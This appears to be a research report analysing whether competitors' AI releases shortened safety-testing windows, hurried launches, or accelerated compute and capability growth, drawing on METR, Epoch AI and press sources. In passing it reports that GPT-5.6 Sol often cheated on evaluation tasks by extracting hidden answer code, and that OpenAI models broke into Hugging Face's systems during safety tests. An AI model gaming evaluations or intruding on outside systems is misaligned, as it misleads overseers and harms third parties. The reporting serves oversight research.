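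Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2024* (2024) found that the share of all American job postings asking for AI skills surprisingly fell after ChatGPT's release, from 2.0% in 2022 to 1.6% in 2023. The data come from Lightcast, a labor-market company that collects postings from more than 51,000 websites.

Lightcast speculated that the fall occurred because large employers of AI staff, such as Amazon, Deloitte and Capital One, posted fewer jobs of all kinds. Amazon also advertised relatively more jobs for drivers and packers and fewer for software developers and data scientists. If Lightcast is right, the fall partly reflects which companies were hiring. Separate data from Indeed Hiring Lab also show a dip. It counted American job titles with at least five postings that mentioned AI in the title, and found 264 in early 2022, 159 in early 2023 and 822 in early 2026. The low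 point came within four months of ChatGPT's release, when most employers had had little time to plan new jobs around it.

Demand for the skills most closely tied to ChatGPT did rise. The share of postings that mentioned generative AI grew more than tenfold in 2023, but only to 0.05% of all postings, too little to offset the decline elsewhere. In 2024 the number of postings that named generative AI as a skill rose from 16,000 to 66,000, according to Lightcast's *Quantifying AI* (2025). This is good evidence that employers, most of whom were not building frontier models, wanted people who could use the new tools.

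Later editions of the Stanford report show the overall share recovering, although Lightcast also revised its earlier figures.

| Edition | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 2.0% | 1.6% | – | – |
| 2025 | – | 1.4% | 1.8% | – |
| 2026 | – | – | – | 2.6% |

Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2025* (2025) lowered the 2023 figure by 0.2 percentage points, half the size of the fall that had attracted attention the year before. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) gives the 2.6% figure for 2025 and warns that past counts may differ from those in earlier editions. For example, the AI share of information-sector postings in 2024 was 9.3% in the 2025 edition but 7.8% in the 2026 edition. Comparing 2.0% for 2022 with 2.6% for 2025 therefore mixes real growth with changes in method. Hatton (2024), in *What Happens When AI Job Postings Go Down?*, also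 cautions against drawing conclusions from 2022 and 2023 alone, because the longer trend is upward.

Whether AI hiring sped up in 2025, the year R1 was released, depends on the measure. AI's share of job postings rose faster than it had the year before. But LinkedIn's figures, which track people who start new jobs, show American AI hiring growing relative to all hiring by about 25% in 2024 and by only 9% in 2025. An analyst could therefore argue that R1 sped up hiring or that it slowed it down, but neither series isolates R1's effect.

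Job postings are also far too broad to show what happened at the leading developers. Our World in Data's *Share of artificial intelligence jobs among all job postings* (2026) explains that Lightcast counts any posting that lists a single AI skill as an AI job, includes work on AI ethics and governance, and updates its list of skills every year. The state figures in the 2026 report imply nearly a million such postings in the United States in 2025. Aspen Tech Labs, which defines AI jobs differently, counted 81,298 AI openings in 2024, about an eighth of the total implied by Lightcast's figures for that year.

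In Aspen's ranking for the last quarter of 2024 (MacTech, 2025), Meta had 283 AI vacancies and Walmart had 232. OpenAI and Anthropic were not in the top ten. Counting vacancies gives a retailer's data analyst the same weight as a researcher who can lead the training of a frontier model. Developers seldom find such researchers through advertisements, and Lightcast's data cover only jobs that employers advertise online. Zuckerberg approached candidates himself and brought in Wang by buying almost half of Wang's company.

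## Time allowed for safety testing, 2022 to 2026

Outside evaluators usually get a model late, when it is nearly ready to sell, so a developer in a hurry can save time by shortening their tests. If rivals' breakthroughs make developers hurry, evaluators should get less time for testing before release once a rival has made one. Some testing periods have become very short, but DeepSeek-R1 doesn't explain the timing well. METR, a nonprofit that tests models for dangerous abilities, had six days with OpenAI's o1-preview in September 2024, four months before R1 came out. It had about three weeks each with o3 in April 2025 and GPT-5 that August.

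### GPT-4's six months and the acceleration forecast

OpenAI spent six months on safety research, risk assessment and revisions before it launched GPT-4 on 14 March 2023. Its *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) gives "acceleration risk" as one reason for taking that time, meaning the risk that competition would lower safety standards, spread bad norms and bring powerful systems sooner.

OpenAI began its safety work on GPT-4 before it released ChatGPT. The six months before GPT-4's launch started in mid-September 2022, and OpenAI had been revising the model and its deployment plan since early August. Because ChatGPT was OpenAI's own product, those six months are evidence of how OpenAI acted when it was well ahead, not of how a company reacts to a rival.

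OpenAI also tried to predict how launching GPT-4 would affect the race. It asked forecasters with strong records in forecasting competitions how changing the launch's timing, its publicity or the way OpenAI sold access would alter measurable signs of acceleration. They predicted less acceleration if OpenAI waited another six months, and also if it publicized GPT-4 more quietly than it had GPT-3.

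OpenAI published the direction of these effects but not their size, and it did not list the signs of acceleration it had asked about. It then launched GPT-4 without the extra six-month delay, which would have lasted until September 2023. Nobody can observe what would have happened if it had waited, so there is no direct way to check even a precise forecast of the benefit.

The forecasters' predictions for the March launch would be easier to check. Suppose they had said that a competitor would match GPT-4 within 9 months of a March launch, or within 14 months of the later one. Anyone could compare the 9-month prediction with what happened. If it was badly wrong, there would be less reason to trust their estimate for the delay.

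Two of OpenAI's broader conclusions can be roughly checked. OpenAI wrote that recent launches had shown the limits of quiet publicity when a new ability is easy to use. That fits ChatGPT, although OpenAI did not name it. OpenAI also expected GPT-4 to affect other countries mainly by raising demand for competing products. Chinese chatbots followed, but two of them, from Zhipu AI and Baidu, came out within two days of GPT-4, too soon for its launch to have prompted them. OpenAI called its forecasting method experimental, and the forecast gave no numbers, so it does not show how much GPT-4 sped anything up.

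### Documented testing windows

*Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models* is the fullest list of testing windows. It quotes developers' system cards (the safety reports they publish with a model) and evaluators' reports. Its author used an AI model, Claude Opus 4.6, for the research, then spot-checked the results and made corrections, and advises readers to check the original sources.

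Other sources support three of the entries. METR writes that it got an earlier version of GPT-4.5 a week before release. It had access to GPT-5 four weeks before release. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) reports that two evaluators had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5. The remaining durations below come from the list's quotations, except the last, which comes from ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*.

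| Model | Release | Evaluator | Documented time | Weekdays, roughly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | September 2024 | METR | 12 days | 9 |
| o1-preview | September 2024 | METR | 6 days | 5 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | METR | About a week | 5 |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | METR | 7 days | 5 |
| o3 and o4-mini | April 2025 | METR | 3 weeks | 15 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | METR | 3 weeks | 15 |
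| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | UK AI Security Institute | 7 days at most | 5 |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | November 2025 | METR | 2 weeks | 10 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | UK AI Security Institute | 8 days | 6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | UK AI Security Institute | 3 working days | 3 |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | SecureBio | 8 days | 6 |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | September 2026 | UK AI Security Institute | None | 0 |

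OpenAI's system card for o3 gives the testing time as 15 days, and METR's report gives it as three weeks. The figures agree if OpenAI counted only working days.

Testing periods had been longer earlier in 2024. Google's outside testers had "a number of weeks" with Gemini 1.5 Pro that February. OpenAI's red-teamers, who try to provoke harmful behavior, started testing GPT-4o in early March, about two and a half months before its public launch, and continued until late June, six weeks after the launch.

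R1 cannot have caused the drop to six days for o1-preview, because METR finished that evaluation on 9 September 2024 and DeepSeek didn't release R1 until January 2025. OpenAI wasn't catching up with a rival either, since o1-preview was the first prominent reasoning model. OpenAI may still have feared that rivals were close, which would fit the report that it gave up some rigor for speed in that launch.

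The lengths of METR's later testing windows at OpenAI don't suggest that R1 shortened them. GPT-4.5 came out 38 days after R1, and METR had one day more with it than with o1-preview, though five days fewer than with the smaller o1-mini. The next two windows were about three times as long as GPT-4.5's. This is weak evidence, because only two METR windows before R1 are documented, both from the same evaluation. OpenAI might also have planned to give METR three weeks with GPT-4.5 and shortened that after R1.

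The list includes only models with a published testing duration, so it omits o3-mini and GPT-5.2, the two models that reporters said OpenAI launched early because of rivals. R1 is very unlikely to have shortened the outside testing of o3-mini, which had apparently finished before R1 came out. GPT-5.2 would be a better test of whether a rival's release reduced testing time. If OpenAI moved that launch up by as much as 20 days because of Gemini 3, it could have given evaluators less time, and a dated record of their access would show whether it did.

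The time Anthropic gave the UK AI Security Institute to test its models before release shrank from about a week in late 2025 to three working days, and then to none for Mythos 5.1. Haste probably had little to do with that last decision, since American organizations did get to test Mythos 5.1 before its release, according to ITPro. ITPro also reports that the decision raised fears of protectionism among American developers. In June, the US government had temporarily restricted exports of two earlier Anthropic models. *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026) cites a Financial Times report that the decision caused concern inside the British government and the institute.

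### The Financial Times report of April 2025

The best-known claim that safety testing time has shrunk comes from an April 2025 Financial Times report on OpenAI. According to *OpenAI used to test its AI models for months* (2025), the report drew on eight people, all OpenAI staff or outside testers, who said they had recently had "just days" for evaluations that would normally get several months. City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in 'reckless' AI push* puts the time at sometimes less than a week, compared with six months for GPT-4. One current tester called the change "reckless".

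Accounts from eight people with direct experience are good evidence that some testers had very little time. But comparing their few days with GPT-4's six months probably exaggerates the fall in testing time. The six months covered OpenAI's whole safety effort, including retraining the model after testers found problems, while the few days were how long one group had with one version. The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development* reports that testers had just days to evaluate o3, but METR worked on o3 and o4-mini for three weeks.

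OpenAI had promised to check whether someone could make a model more dangerous by training it further, for example on biology. The Decoder, citing the article, reported that OpenAI had done this only with older, less capable models. A former employee also criticized OpenAI for testing checkpoints, unfinished versions that developers go on to change, instead of the model it released.

OpenAI replied that the checkpoints were nearly identical to the final models and that automation had made testing more efficient. Johannes Heidecke, its head of safety systems, said the company had found a good balance between speed and thoroughness. Automation could well explain part of the fall in testing time, since a computer can run thousands of test questions overnight and a company can reuse its tests on the next model. But people still have to design tests for new abilities and work out why a model failed.

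The Financial Times' sources blamed competition for the shorter testing, but it isn't clear that they blamed DeepSeek. The Decoder and City AM both name Google, Meta and xAI as the rivals OpenAI wanted to keep up with. *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025), from Investing.com, mentions DeepSeek as general background. The Financial Times report therefore supports the view that competition shortened testing, but it doesn't connect the change to any one release.

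### The European guideline of 20 business days

Under the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most model evaluations. None of the evaluations in the table lasted that long. The three working days for Claude Opus 4.6 were 15% of that minimum, and METR's three weeks with GPT-5 were 75%.

GPT-5's testing period meets the guideline if we count the days METR had access to the model rather than the days it spent working on the evaluation. METR received its first version on 10 July 2025, 20 weekdays before OpenAI released the model on 7 August. METR delivered preliminary results on 1 August, and it isn't clear whether it still had access after that.

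Charnock and colleagues argue that evaluators with one to three weeks can often find only obvious problems. These evaluators can use existing tests and simple prompts, but they usually lack time to design new methods or rerun tests that failed for technical reasons. A longer window takes more of the developer's staff time and may delay the launch. It can also make the results less relevant, because the developer may change the model substantially during testing.

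A test period shorter than the guideline doesn't prove that testing time has fallen. The Code describes what evaluators need, and there is no good record of how many had 20 business days before 2024. A minor update may also need less time. AEF-1, a separate standard for outside evaluations, says that at least 20 business days are often necessary for "substantially novel systems".

### Why a shorter window can be misleading

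Evaluators may have less time to test a model than the period between receiving it and its launch. US government evaluators had a one-week window for Claude Opus 4.5, which included at least two or three days of red-teaming. Apollo Research, which tests whether models deceive people, received Claude Opus 4.6 on 24 January 2026 and another version two days later. The model launched on 5 February, but Apollo has indicated that it had less time than those dates suggest. It gave no formal assessment because the experiments it needed would have taken too long to develop.

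In July 2026, testers told Axios that they were getting far less time than before, in some cases days instead of weeks. The number of tests they can run each day also matters. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* reports that researchers often share one connection to the model, with a limit on its use. If a limit halves the number of tests an evaluator can run each day, the evaluator can run only as many in two weeks as they otherwise could in one. Bigger tests also need more computing power. A harder cybersecurity test might require buying information about unpublished software flaws, at $50,000 to $100,000 each.

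Evaluators of the same model can also get very different amounts of time. METR worked on GPT-5 for three weeks, and a team testing its resistance to hidden malicious instructions worked for two. Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, spent several weeks on it with more than 70 experts. An analyst who compared METR's three weeks with GPT-5 to SecureBio's eight days with GPT-5.5 would find a fall of more than 60%, even if each organization had as much time as the year before.

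Short testing periods are easier to justify when a new model improves only slightly on earlier ones. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 describes the model as an upgrade to Opus 4.8 and no more capable overall than Fable 5, which the company had already assessed. When evaluating GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR could build on its earlier judgment of how dangerous modest improvements on GPT-5 might be.

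Suppose a company releases one large model a year and gives evaluators 40 days with it, then switches to five smaller updates with 8 days each. The window for each release shrinks by 80%, but evaluators still get 40 days a year. If they need two days to set up their tests each time, their useful time falls from 38 days a year to 30, or by 21%. The yearly total would be misleading if one of the five updates were a large advance, because evaluators would have only six useful days to test it.

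More time doesn't always produce a clear answer either. METR (2026) tried to estimate the length of software task, measured in human working time, that GPT-5.6 Sol could complete with a 50% success rate. The model cheated often, for example by extracting hidden source code that contained the expected answer. The estimate was 11.3 hours when cheating counted as failure, and more than 270 hours when it counted as success. Excluding those attempts gave 71 hours, with a plausible range of 13 to 11,400 hours. METR had unusually deep access, including to the model's raw reasoning, but its account doesn't give the length of the testing period.

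Missing cases may bias the whole record, because evaluators who were unhappy with a short testing window might keep quiet about it. Testing before release is mostly voluntary, and Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, told Axios that evaluators have to stay on companies' "good side". METR worked on GPT-5.6 Sol under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI had to approve METR's public summary. METR says the review did not change its conclusions.

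METR's *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control* lists no reports on individual models between November 2025 and June 2026, but METR still worked with developers on a broader risk assessment in February and March 2026. The same page lists METR's evaluation of DeepSeek's R1 as having no company involvement. METR published that evaluation on 5 March 2025, 44 days after DeepSeek released the model to the public.

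### Safety work that delayed models

The time before a public release has also become a less complete measure of safety testing. Marius Hobbhahn, Apollo's chief executive, argues that outside testers should start earlier because a capable model with bad aims could do harm during training or internal tests. His argument gained support in July 2026, when OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during OpenAI's safety tests.

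OpenAI later slowed its model development. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), which the company published on 18 August, describes a two-week pause in one stage of training for models it intended to release. The largest planned run of that kind was still on hold. OpenAI had also found evidence that a coming model, Astra, might be able to carry out very serious cyberattacks. New monitoring used about 20% as much computing power as the activity it monitored, which left less for research.

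The Next Web (2026) reports that Astra's cyber abilities delayed its release. OpenAI launched it as GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, 27 days after deciding that it might have reached the critical level. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the model also had to pass tests of its behavior before staff could use it widely. Neither the delay nor these tests would give outside evaluators more time, so they would not appear in the table. The delays show that a leading developer could still slow down in 2026, when competition was at least as strong as after R1. But OpenAI slowed down because of dangers in its own models, and a company may be slower to act when the danger is less obvious.

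### OpenAI's rule about rivals' safeguards

The length of a testing window doesn't show why evaluators were given that much time. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its rules for handling dangerous abilities, provides some evidence about motive. On 15 April 2025, the day before it released o3, OpenAI added a provision that it might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first have to confirm that the risks had changed and judge that the adjustment would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It also promised to announce the change publicly and to keep its own safeguards more protective.

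The provision makes a rival's release an accepted reason for OpenAI to change its safety requirements. One argument for this is that strict limits on OpenAI's model prevent less harm if anyone can already download a model that helps build a weapon. But if several developers adopt the same rule, each can point to another's weaker safeguards, and standards may gradually fall. By contrast, OpenAI promised in its Charter, its statement of principles, to stop competing with a safety-conscious project that came close to building artificial general intelligence first, and to help it instead. OpenAI quoted this promise in its GPT-4 report.

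OpenAI added the provision 85 days after the release of R1, which anyone could download and modify, so the two may be connected. But OpenAI had many other competitors by then. The provision also concerns safeguards, not the length of testing, and adding it doesn't show that OpenAI has used it. If OpenAI keeps its promise to announce any adjustment, outsiders will have a date and a stated reason, which they lack for testing windows.

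### An experiment on falling behind

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, tested how people balance speed and safety against a competitor. The experiment ran between June 2024 and July 2025, and 340 of the 471 people recruited online finished it. Participants played in pairs, each as a company in a technology race. In every round they chose Safe development, which moved them forward one step, or Unsafe development, which moved them 1.5 steps and paid more. After the fifth round, each round had a 20% chance of being the last.

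The player who was ahead at the end won 100 points, worth £2. But a winner who had chosen Unsafe might suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the game:

chance of setback = maximum risk × share of rounds played Unsafe

The maximum risk was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. With a maximum of 60%, a winner who had played Unsafe in half the rounds had a 30% chance of losing everything.

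Fernández Domingos and Han predicted before the experiment that people would play more safely at 90% than at 60%, and that their general willingness to take risks would affect their choices. The results supported neither prediction. From the second round on, participants in both groups chose Unsafe 56% of the time. In the 10% group, which the researchers added later, the figure was 64%. But that group had a different mix of participants (69% were from South Africa, compared with 23% in the 60% group), and the difference in Unsafe choices was not statistically significant after adjusting for this and other characteristics.

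The paper's main findings come from analyses that the researchers planned after seeing these results. They used 2,888 decisions by 338 people.

| Situation in the previous round | Estimated effect on the odds of choosing Unsafe |
|---|---|
| Rival chose Unsafe instead of Safe (participant chose Safe) | +83% |
| Participant one step further behind (both chose Safe) | +34% |
| Participant one step further behind (participant chose Unsafe, rival Safe) | −16% |

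In the paper's fullest model, the rival's choice has a fairly large effect. The coefficients imply that a participant with a 50% chance of choosing Unsafe would have a 65% chance after seeing the rival do so. Falling behind has a smaller and less certain effect. It would raise a 50% chance to 57% if both players had just chosen Safe, but lower it to 46% if only the participant had chosen Unsafe. The increase was only just statistically significant (p = 0.048), and was not significant when the researchers left out each participant's first choice. In a simpler model, people who were ahead chose Unsafe slightly more often. The paper's title therefore claims more than the data support.

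Even the rival's estimated effect depends on the method. In the type of analysis the researchers had planned in advance, the estimate was a 33% increase in the odds, which narrowly missed statistical significance. The researchers caution that none of these estimates isolates cause and effect, because each choice depends on everything both players did before it.

The rules of the game may explain some of the behavior. Only winners could suffer a setback, so a player who was far behind could choose Unsafe at little risk. But an AI company that comes second can still release a model that harms people. Everyone in the experiment had a rival, so it didn't measure how much more safely people would have played alone. Unsafe paid more in each round whatever the other player did, so some people would presumably have chosen it without any race.

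Companies also differ from people who play for a few pounds over about 20 minutes. They have safety staff, regulators, customers and reputations to consider, and they can delay a launch without losing the whole race. They can rarely see how much testing a rival has done, whereas participants saw each other's choices after every round. The experiment makes it more believable that unsafe conduct by one competitor encourages it in another, which is the situation OpenAI's provision covers. It doesn't measure by how many days a rival's release reduces testing. The shortest METR testing window on record at OpenAI was for o1-preview, a model that put the company ahead of its rivals.

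## Release intervals, training compute and capability across the industry

Several AI companies could each launch a model a week earlier in response to a rival's breakthrough without any of them training a better model sooner. To test whether such responses sped up the industry as a whole, analysts can compare launch dates across companies, then check whether training compute or test scores rose faster than before.

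### How closely the leader follows its rivals

Anthropic's median frontier release came one week after a rival's, according to Zhang, Zhang and Xu (2026) in *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital*. They studied the OpenRouter marketplace, where Anthropic earned more than any other developer in 106 of 116 weeks. They counted a model version as frontier if it ranked in the top tenth by capability among versions available in the week it appeared. Thirty versions qualified between February 2024 and May 2026, and eight were Anthropic's.

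A week looks like a quick reply, but a company that ignored its rivals would also launch soon after one of them fairly often. Suppose rivals make N releases a year at independent random times. The chance of t days passing without one is e^(−Nt/365). Setting that chance to one half gives the median time since the last rival release:

median wait = 365 × ln 2 / N days

Anthropic's rivals made only 22 frontier releases in the 116 weeks, or about 10 a year. At 36 a year, the median wait for a rival release would be seven days, so a one-week gap would be no evidence of a reaction.

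| Releases counted | Number a year | Median wait if timing is random |
|---|---|---|
| Rivals' frontier versions | 10 | 26 days |
| All versions in the top tenth | 11 | 23 days |
| All versions in the top quarter | 28 | 9 days |
| Number needed for a one-week wait | 36 | 7 days |

The second and third rows use Zhang and colleagues' rates for the whole marketplace, including Anthropic's own versions. Under the definition that matches their finding, Anthropic followed its rivals much more closely than random timing predicts. Counting slightly weaker models as well would leave little difference from random timing.

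Eight releases is a very small sample, and the data give only the week of each release, so releases in consecutive weeks can be one to 13 days apart. If at least five of the eight came within seven days of a rival's release, random timing would produce that result about 0.5% of the time. If at least five came in the same calendar week as a rival's release or the week after, random timing would produce that result about 7% of the time.

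The calculation also assumes that rivals launch independently of one another, but developers buy the same chips, read the same research and avoid launching around the same holidays. If a new training method makes four companies' models ready in the same month, their launches will bunch together even if none of them is reacting to the others. Zhang and colleagues describe Anthropic's timing as partly a response to rivals, but launch dates alone aren't enough to distinguish a response from a shared cause.

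A better test would compare the time from the last rival release to each Anthropic launch with the time from that launch to the next rival release. If timing is random, the two gaps have the same median. Causes that affect all the companies shorten both. If Anthropic reacts to rivals but they don't react to it, the gap before its launches should be shorter than the gap after them. If everyone reacts, the two gaps may look alike again, and only schedules set before the rival's release would show the reaction.

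Sales data have the same problem. On OpenRouter, a version's share of revenue fell by an average of about 23% in the four weeks after a comparable rival release, and by about 21% in the rare four-week periods without one. By Zhang and colleagues' accounting, rivals' newer versions take most of the lost share over a year, but they arrive so often that an event study can't isolate the effect of any one of them.

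### A model of when companies release

Zhang and colleagues also built a model of release timing with two identical developers. Each month, each developer either pays a fixed cost to release a version at the research frontier or keeps its current version. Customers favor more capable versions, so the choice depends on how far both developers' current versions have fallen behind the frontier.

In this model, a company that moves slightly ahead of its rivals raises its market share from 27% to 46%, while one that falls behind by the same amount drops to 14%. Because the gain is larger than the loss, the two developers take turns in the lead and never release in the same month.

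| Cost of a release (% of the market's annual revenue) | Releases per company a year, competing | Releases per company a year, maximizing joint profit | Median months after the rival's release |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 6 | 4 | 1 |
| 0.6 | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| 4 | 1.5 | 1.3 | 6 |
| 6 | 1.2 | 1.1 | 5 |

At costs between 1% and 3%, the model has no stable solution of this type, because each company's best reply keeps changing in response to the other's. At costs where a stable solution exists, competition increases the number of releases, by as much as half when releases are cheap. But Zhang and colleagues assume that the research frontier advances at a fixed rate whatever the companies do. The model therefore supports the idea that rivalry changes launch dates, but it can't test whether rivalry speeds up research.

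It also can't reproduce a one-week gap, because the companies decide only once a month. The real market has more than two developers, which shortens the time since the last release by any rival.

### Claude Opus 5 and Kimi K3

Anthropic released Claude Opus 5 on 24 July 2026, eight days after Moonshot AI released Kimi K3. Taboga writes that American companies responded to K3 "with rapid product releases". A company can move a launch in eight days but needs far longer to train a new model.

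Other developers released models throughout that summer. Epoch AI lists release dates and scores for the models in its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines results from many tests into one scale. On 34 of the 36 days from 9 July to 13 August, at least one developer other than Anthropic had released a listed model in the previous eight days. An Anthropic release on almost any of those days would have looked like a response to a rival. Opus 5 came out three days after Google's Gemini 3.6 Flash and 15 days after OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

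Anthropic's earlier releases give a rough estimate of when Opus 5 would have appeared without K3.

| Opus version | Release date | Days since the previous version |
|---|---|---|
| 4.5 | 24 November 2025 | – |
| 4.6 | 5 February 2026 | 73 |
| 4.7 | 16 April 2026 | 70 |
| 4.8 | 28 May 2026 | 42 |
| 5 | 24 July 2026 | 57 |

The three earlier intervals average 62 days, which would have put Opus 5 on 29 July. It came out five days earlier, well within the normal range given that the intervals vary by a month. Anthropic could still have moved the launch by a week or two because of K3.

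Anthropic also faced a more capable rival than K3. K3 scored 157.3 on the ECI, about the same as Opus 4.8 (157.7) and below both GPT-5.6 Sol (161.1) and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 (162.5). K3 mattered for other reasons, such as its price and Moonshot's plan to publish the weights. But Taboga notes that Moonshot had to pause new subscriptions because it couldn't meet demand, which gave competitors some relief.

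Opus 5 scored 161.6, slightly less than Fable 5, which had come out on 9 June. No model in Epoch AI's list from the four weeks after K3 beat Fable 5 either. The differences between the top scores are smaller than the margins of error, so Opus 5 may have been the better model. Still, these launches did not visibly raise the highest capability available to the public.

### Do laboratories hold finished models in reserve?

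A company could respond to a rival within days if it already had a finished, unreleased model. Some people suspect that companies hold such models back and release them when a competitor attracts attention.

No public evidence shows a laboratory holding back a finished model until a rival released one. OpenAI had finalized o3-mini before R1 came out, and customers were testing GPT-5.2 weeks before its launch, but companies need some weeks to test a model and prepare to serve it. OpenAI delayed Astra for longer, but it did so because of the model's dangerous abilities. To establish that a company held a model in reserve, an investigator would need the date the model was ready to launch, and messages or plans that tied its release to a competitor's.

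Delaying a finished model's release also reduces its advantage over rivals. The best models have recently gained about 14 ECI points a year, so a model held back for three months would face competitors roughly 3.5 points better. Opus 5 was only 4.3 points ahead of K3. The company also gives up sales during the delay, and Zhang and colleagues found that a frontier version's share of revenue halves within about twelve weeks of its first month on sale. A short delay to prepare a launch is plausible, but keeping a large stock of finished models only to answer rivals would be expensive.

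### Training compute

If rivals' breakthroughs made developers attempt larger projects, the computing power used to train the biggest models should have grown faster afterward. Epoch AI estimates that training compute for frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, with a range of four to six. This single growth rate covers a period that began almost three years before ChatGPT, and it shows no sign of a break after ChatGPT or R1, even though sales of AI chips surged in 2023.

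It doesn't rule one out, though. Over two years, training compute would grow 16-fold at the bottom of Epoch AI's range and 36-fold at the top, so a moderate change in the growth rate could easily go unnoticed. The record of large training runs is also incomplete. The largest run Epoch AI knows of is for xAI's Grok 4, released in July 2025, which used about 5×10^26 arithmetic operations. On the trend, the largest run a year later would have used about 2.5×10^27.

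At fivefold growth a year, training compute doubles about every 5.2 months. If a rival's breakthrough prompted a one-time increase in budgets that permanently doubled the size of the largest training runs but left their growth rate unchanged, developers would reach every later level of compute about five months sooner. The gain would keep increasing only if the growth rate also rose.

### When capability growth sped up

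Capability began to rise faster long after ChatGPT's release and before R1's. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested four measures: the ECI, METR's task-length measure, a combined mathematics score and a score from WeirdML V2, a set of machine-learning tasks. Epoch AI fitted eight kinds of curve to the earlier results and checked how well each predicted later ones, mainly over the following six months. Progress had sped up on three of the measures. The best description was one straight line for ordinary models and a separate one for reasoning models, which started higher and rose two to three times as fast.

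More frequent releases could make progress look faster, so Epoch AI repeated the analysis with scores interpolated for each day between record-setting models. It still found that progress had accelerated on three measures but not on WeirdML V2. WeirdML V2's tasks allow only five attempts and no outside tools, and Epoch AI had little data for it from before reasoning models. The other three measures consist largely of programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers, so progress in other work may not have accelerated as much.

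ECI scores rose by 14 points a year for reasoning models and 6 for other models, according to Epoch AI's update with data to September 2026. An earlier analysis reported by Epoch AI looked for the date when growth changed and put it in April 2024, when the rate rose from about 8 to 15 points a year. It also found a 40% acceleration in METR's measure in October 2024.

| Event | Date | Time after ChatGPT | Time before R1 |
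|---|---|---|---|
| Estimated break in the ECI | April 2024 | About 17 months | About 9 months |
| OpenAI releases its first reasoning models | 12 September 2024 | 21 months | 4 months |
| Estimated break in METR's measure | October 2024 | About 23 months | About 3 months |

R1 can't have caused a change that began before its release. Reasoning models are a much better candidate, although the estimated ECI break comes five months before the first of them. That gap may come from the method, because a fitted line that can bend but not jump has to start bending early to meet a sudden rise in September. Epoch AI also points out that, at about the same time, developers used more computing power for each answer, trained models to reason in writing, and used more reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful results.

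ChatGPT could have contributed indirectly by attracting money in 2023 that paid for the chips and experiments behind reasoning models in 2024. The delay of almost two years is long enough for that. But there was no clear acceleration in the first year after its release. GPT-4 scored 126.2 in March 2023, and the next model to beat it, Claude 3 Opus, scored 126.5 in February 2024. The margins of error are about five points, so the true gain could have been larger. Epoch AI also warns that its estimates from before 2023 are very uncertain, which makes it hard to compare growth before and after ChatGPT.

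A later effect of R1 is also hard to find. Thirteen reasoning models set ECI records between September 2024 and June 2026, but only two came out before R1, too few to measure the earlier growth rate. The scores of the eleven later models stayed close to a single straight line. GPT-5, released almost 200 days after R1, scored 150.0, compared with 150.1 on the line. R1 may have helped less advanced developers catch up, but that would not appear in a record of the best score each month.

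### How much of the acceleration comes from the tests

METR's time horizon measures how long a software task would take a human if a model has a 50% chance of completing it. The estimate depends heavily on the choice of tasks. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) enlarged the set from 170 tasks to 228 and re-estimated the trend.

| Period | Doubling time, old tasks | Doubling time, new tasks |
|---|---|---|
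| Since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

Doubling times have been shorter in recent years under both sets of tasks, which suggests acceleration. But switching to the new tasks alone cut the doubling time since 2023 by 34 days, because estimates for GPT-4 fell and those for newer models rose. METR had measured human times for only five of the 31 tasks that should take people at least eight hours, and estimated the others.

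Some of the speed-up in 2024 may also come from the time-horizon scale. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalyzed the 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that among tasks that took people about 2 to 30 minutes, longer ones were hardly more difficult for AI. Raising a model's time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours. METR's revised estimates put GPT-4 at about 3.5 minutes in March 2023 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet at 60 minutes in February 2025, so frontier models crossed this easier range at about the time progress appeared to speed up.

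*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found the doubling time much more reliable than the horizons themselves. A large systematic error in the human task times could make every horizon 2.3 times too long or too short, but none of the variations tested changed the doubling time by more than 10%. This doesn't contradict Fithian, because an error that multiplies every time by the same factor leaves the growth rate unchanged, while an easy stretch in the middle of the scale affects it only while models are crossing that stretch.

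Measurements from 2026 are less certain still. In May, METR warned in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that results above 16 hours were unreliable with the existing tasks. METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), added much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models kept improving exponentially at some things but were weaker at work that needed judgment. METR's staff found none of the model-designed evaluations useful.

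Another METR study that month suggested that AI might be doubling the pace of progress at Anthropic. If so, capability could rise faster in late 2026 because AI is doing more of the research, whatever competitors release. That would be another confounder for anyone looking for a break after Kimi K3.

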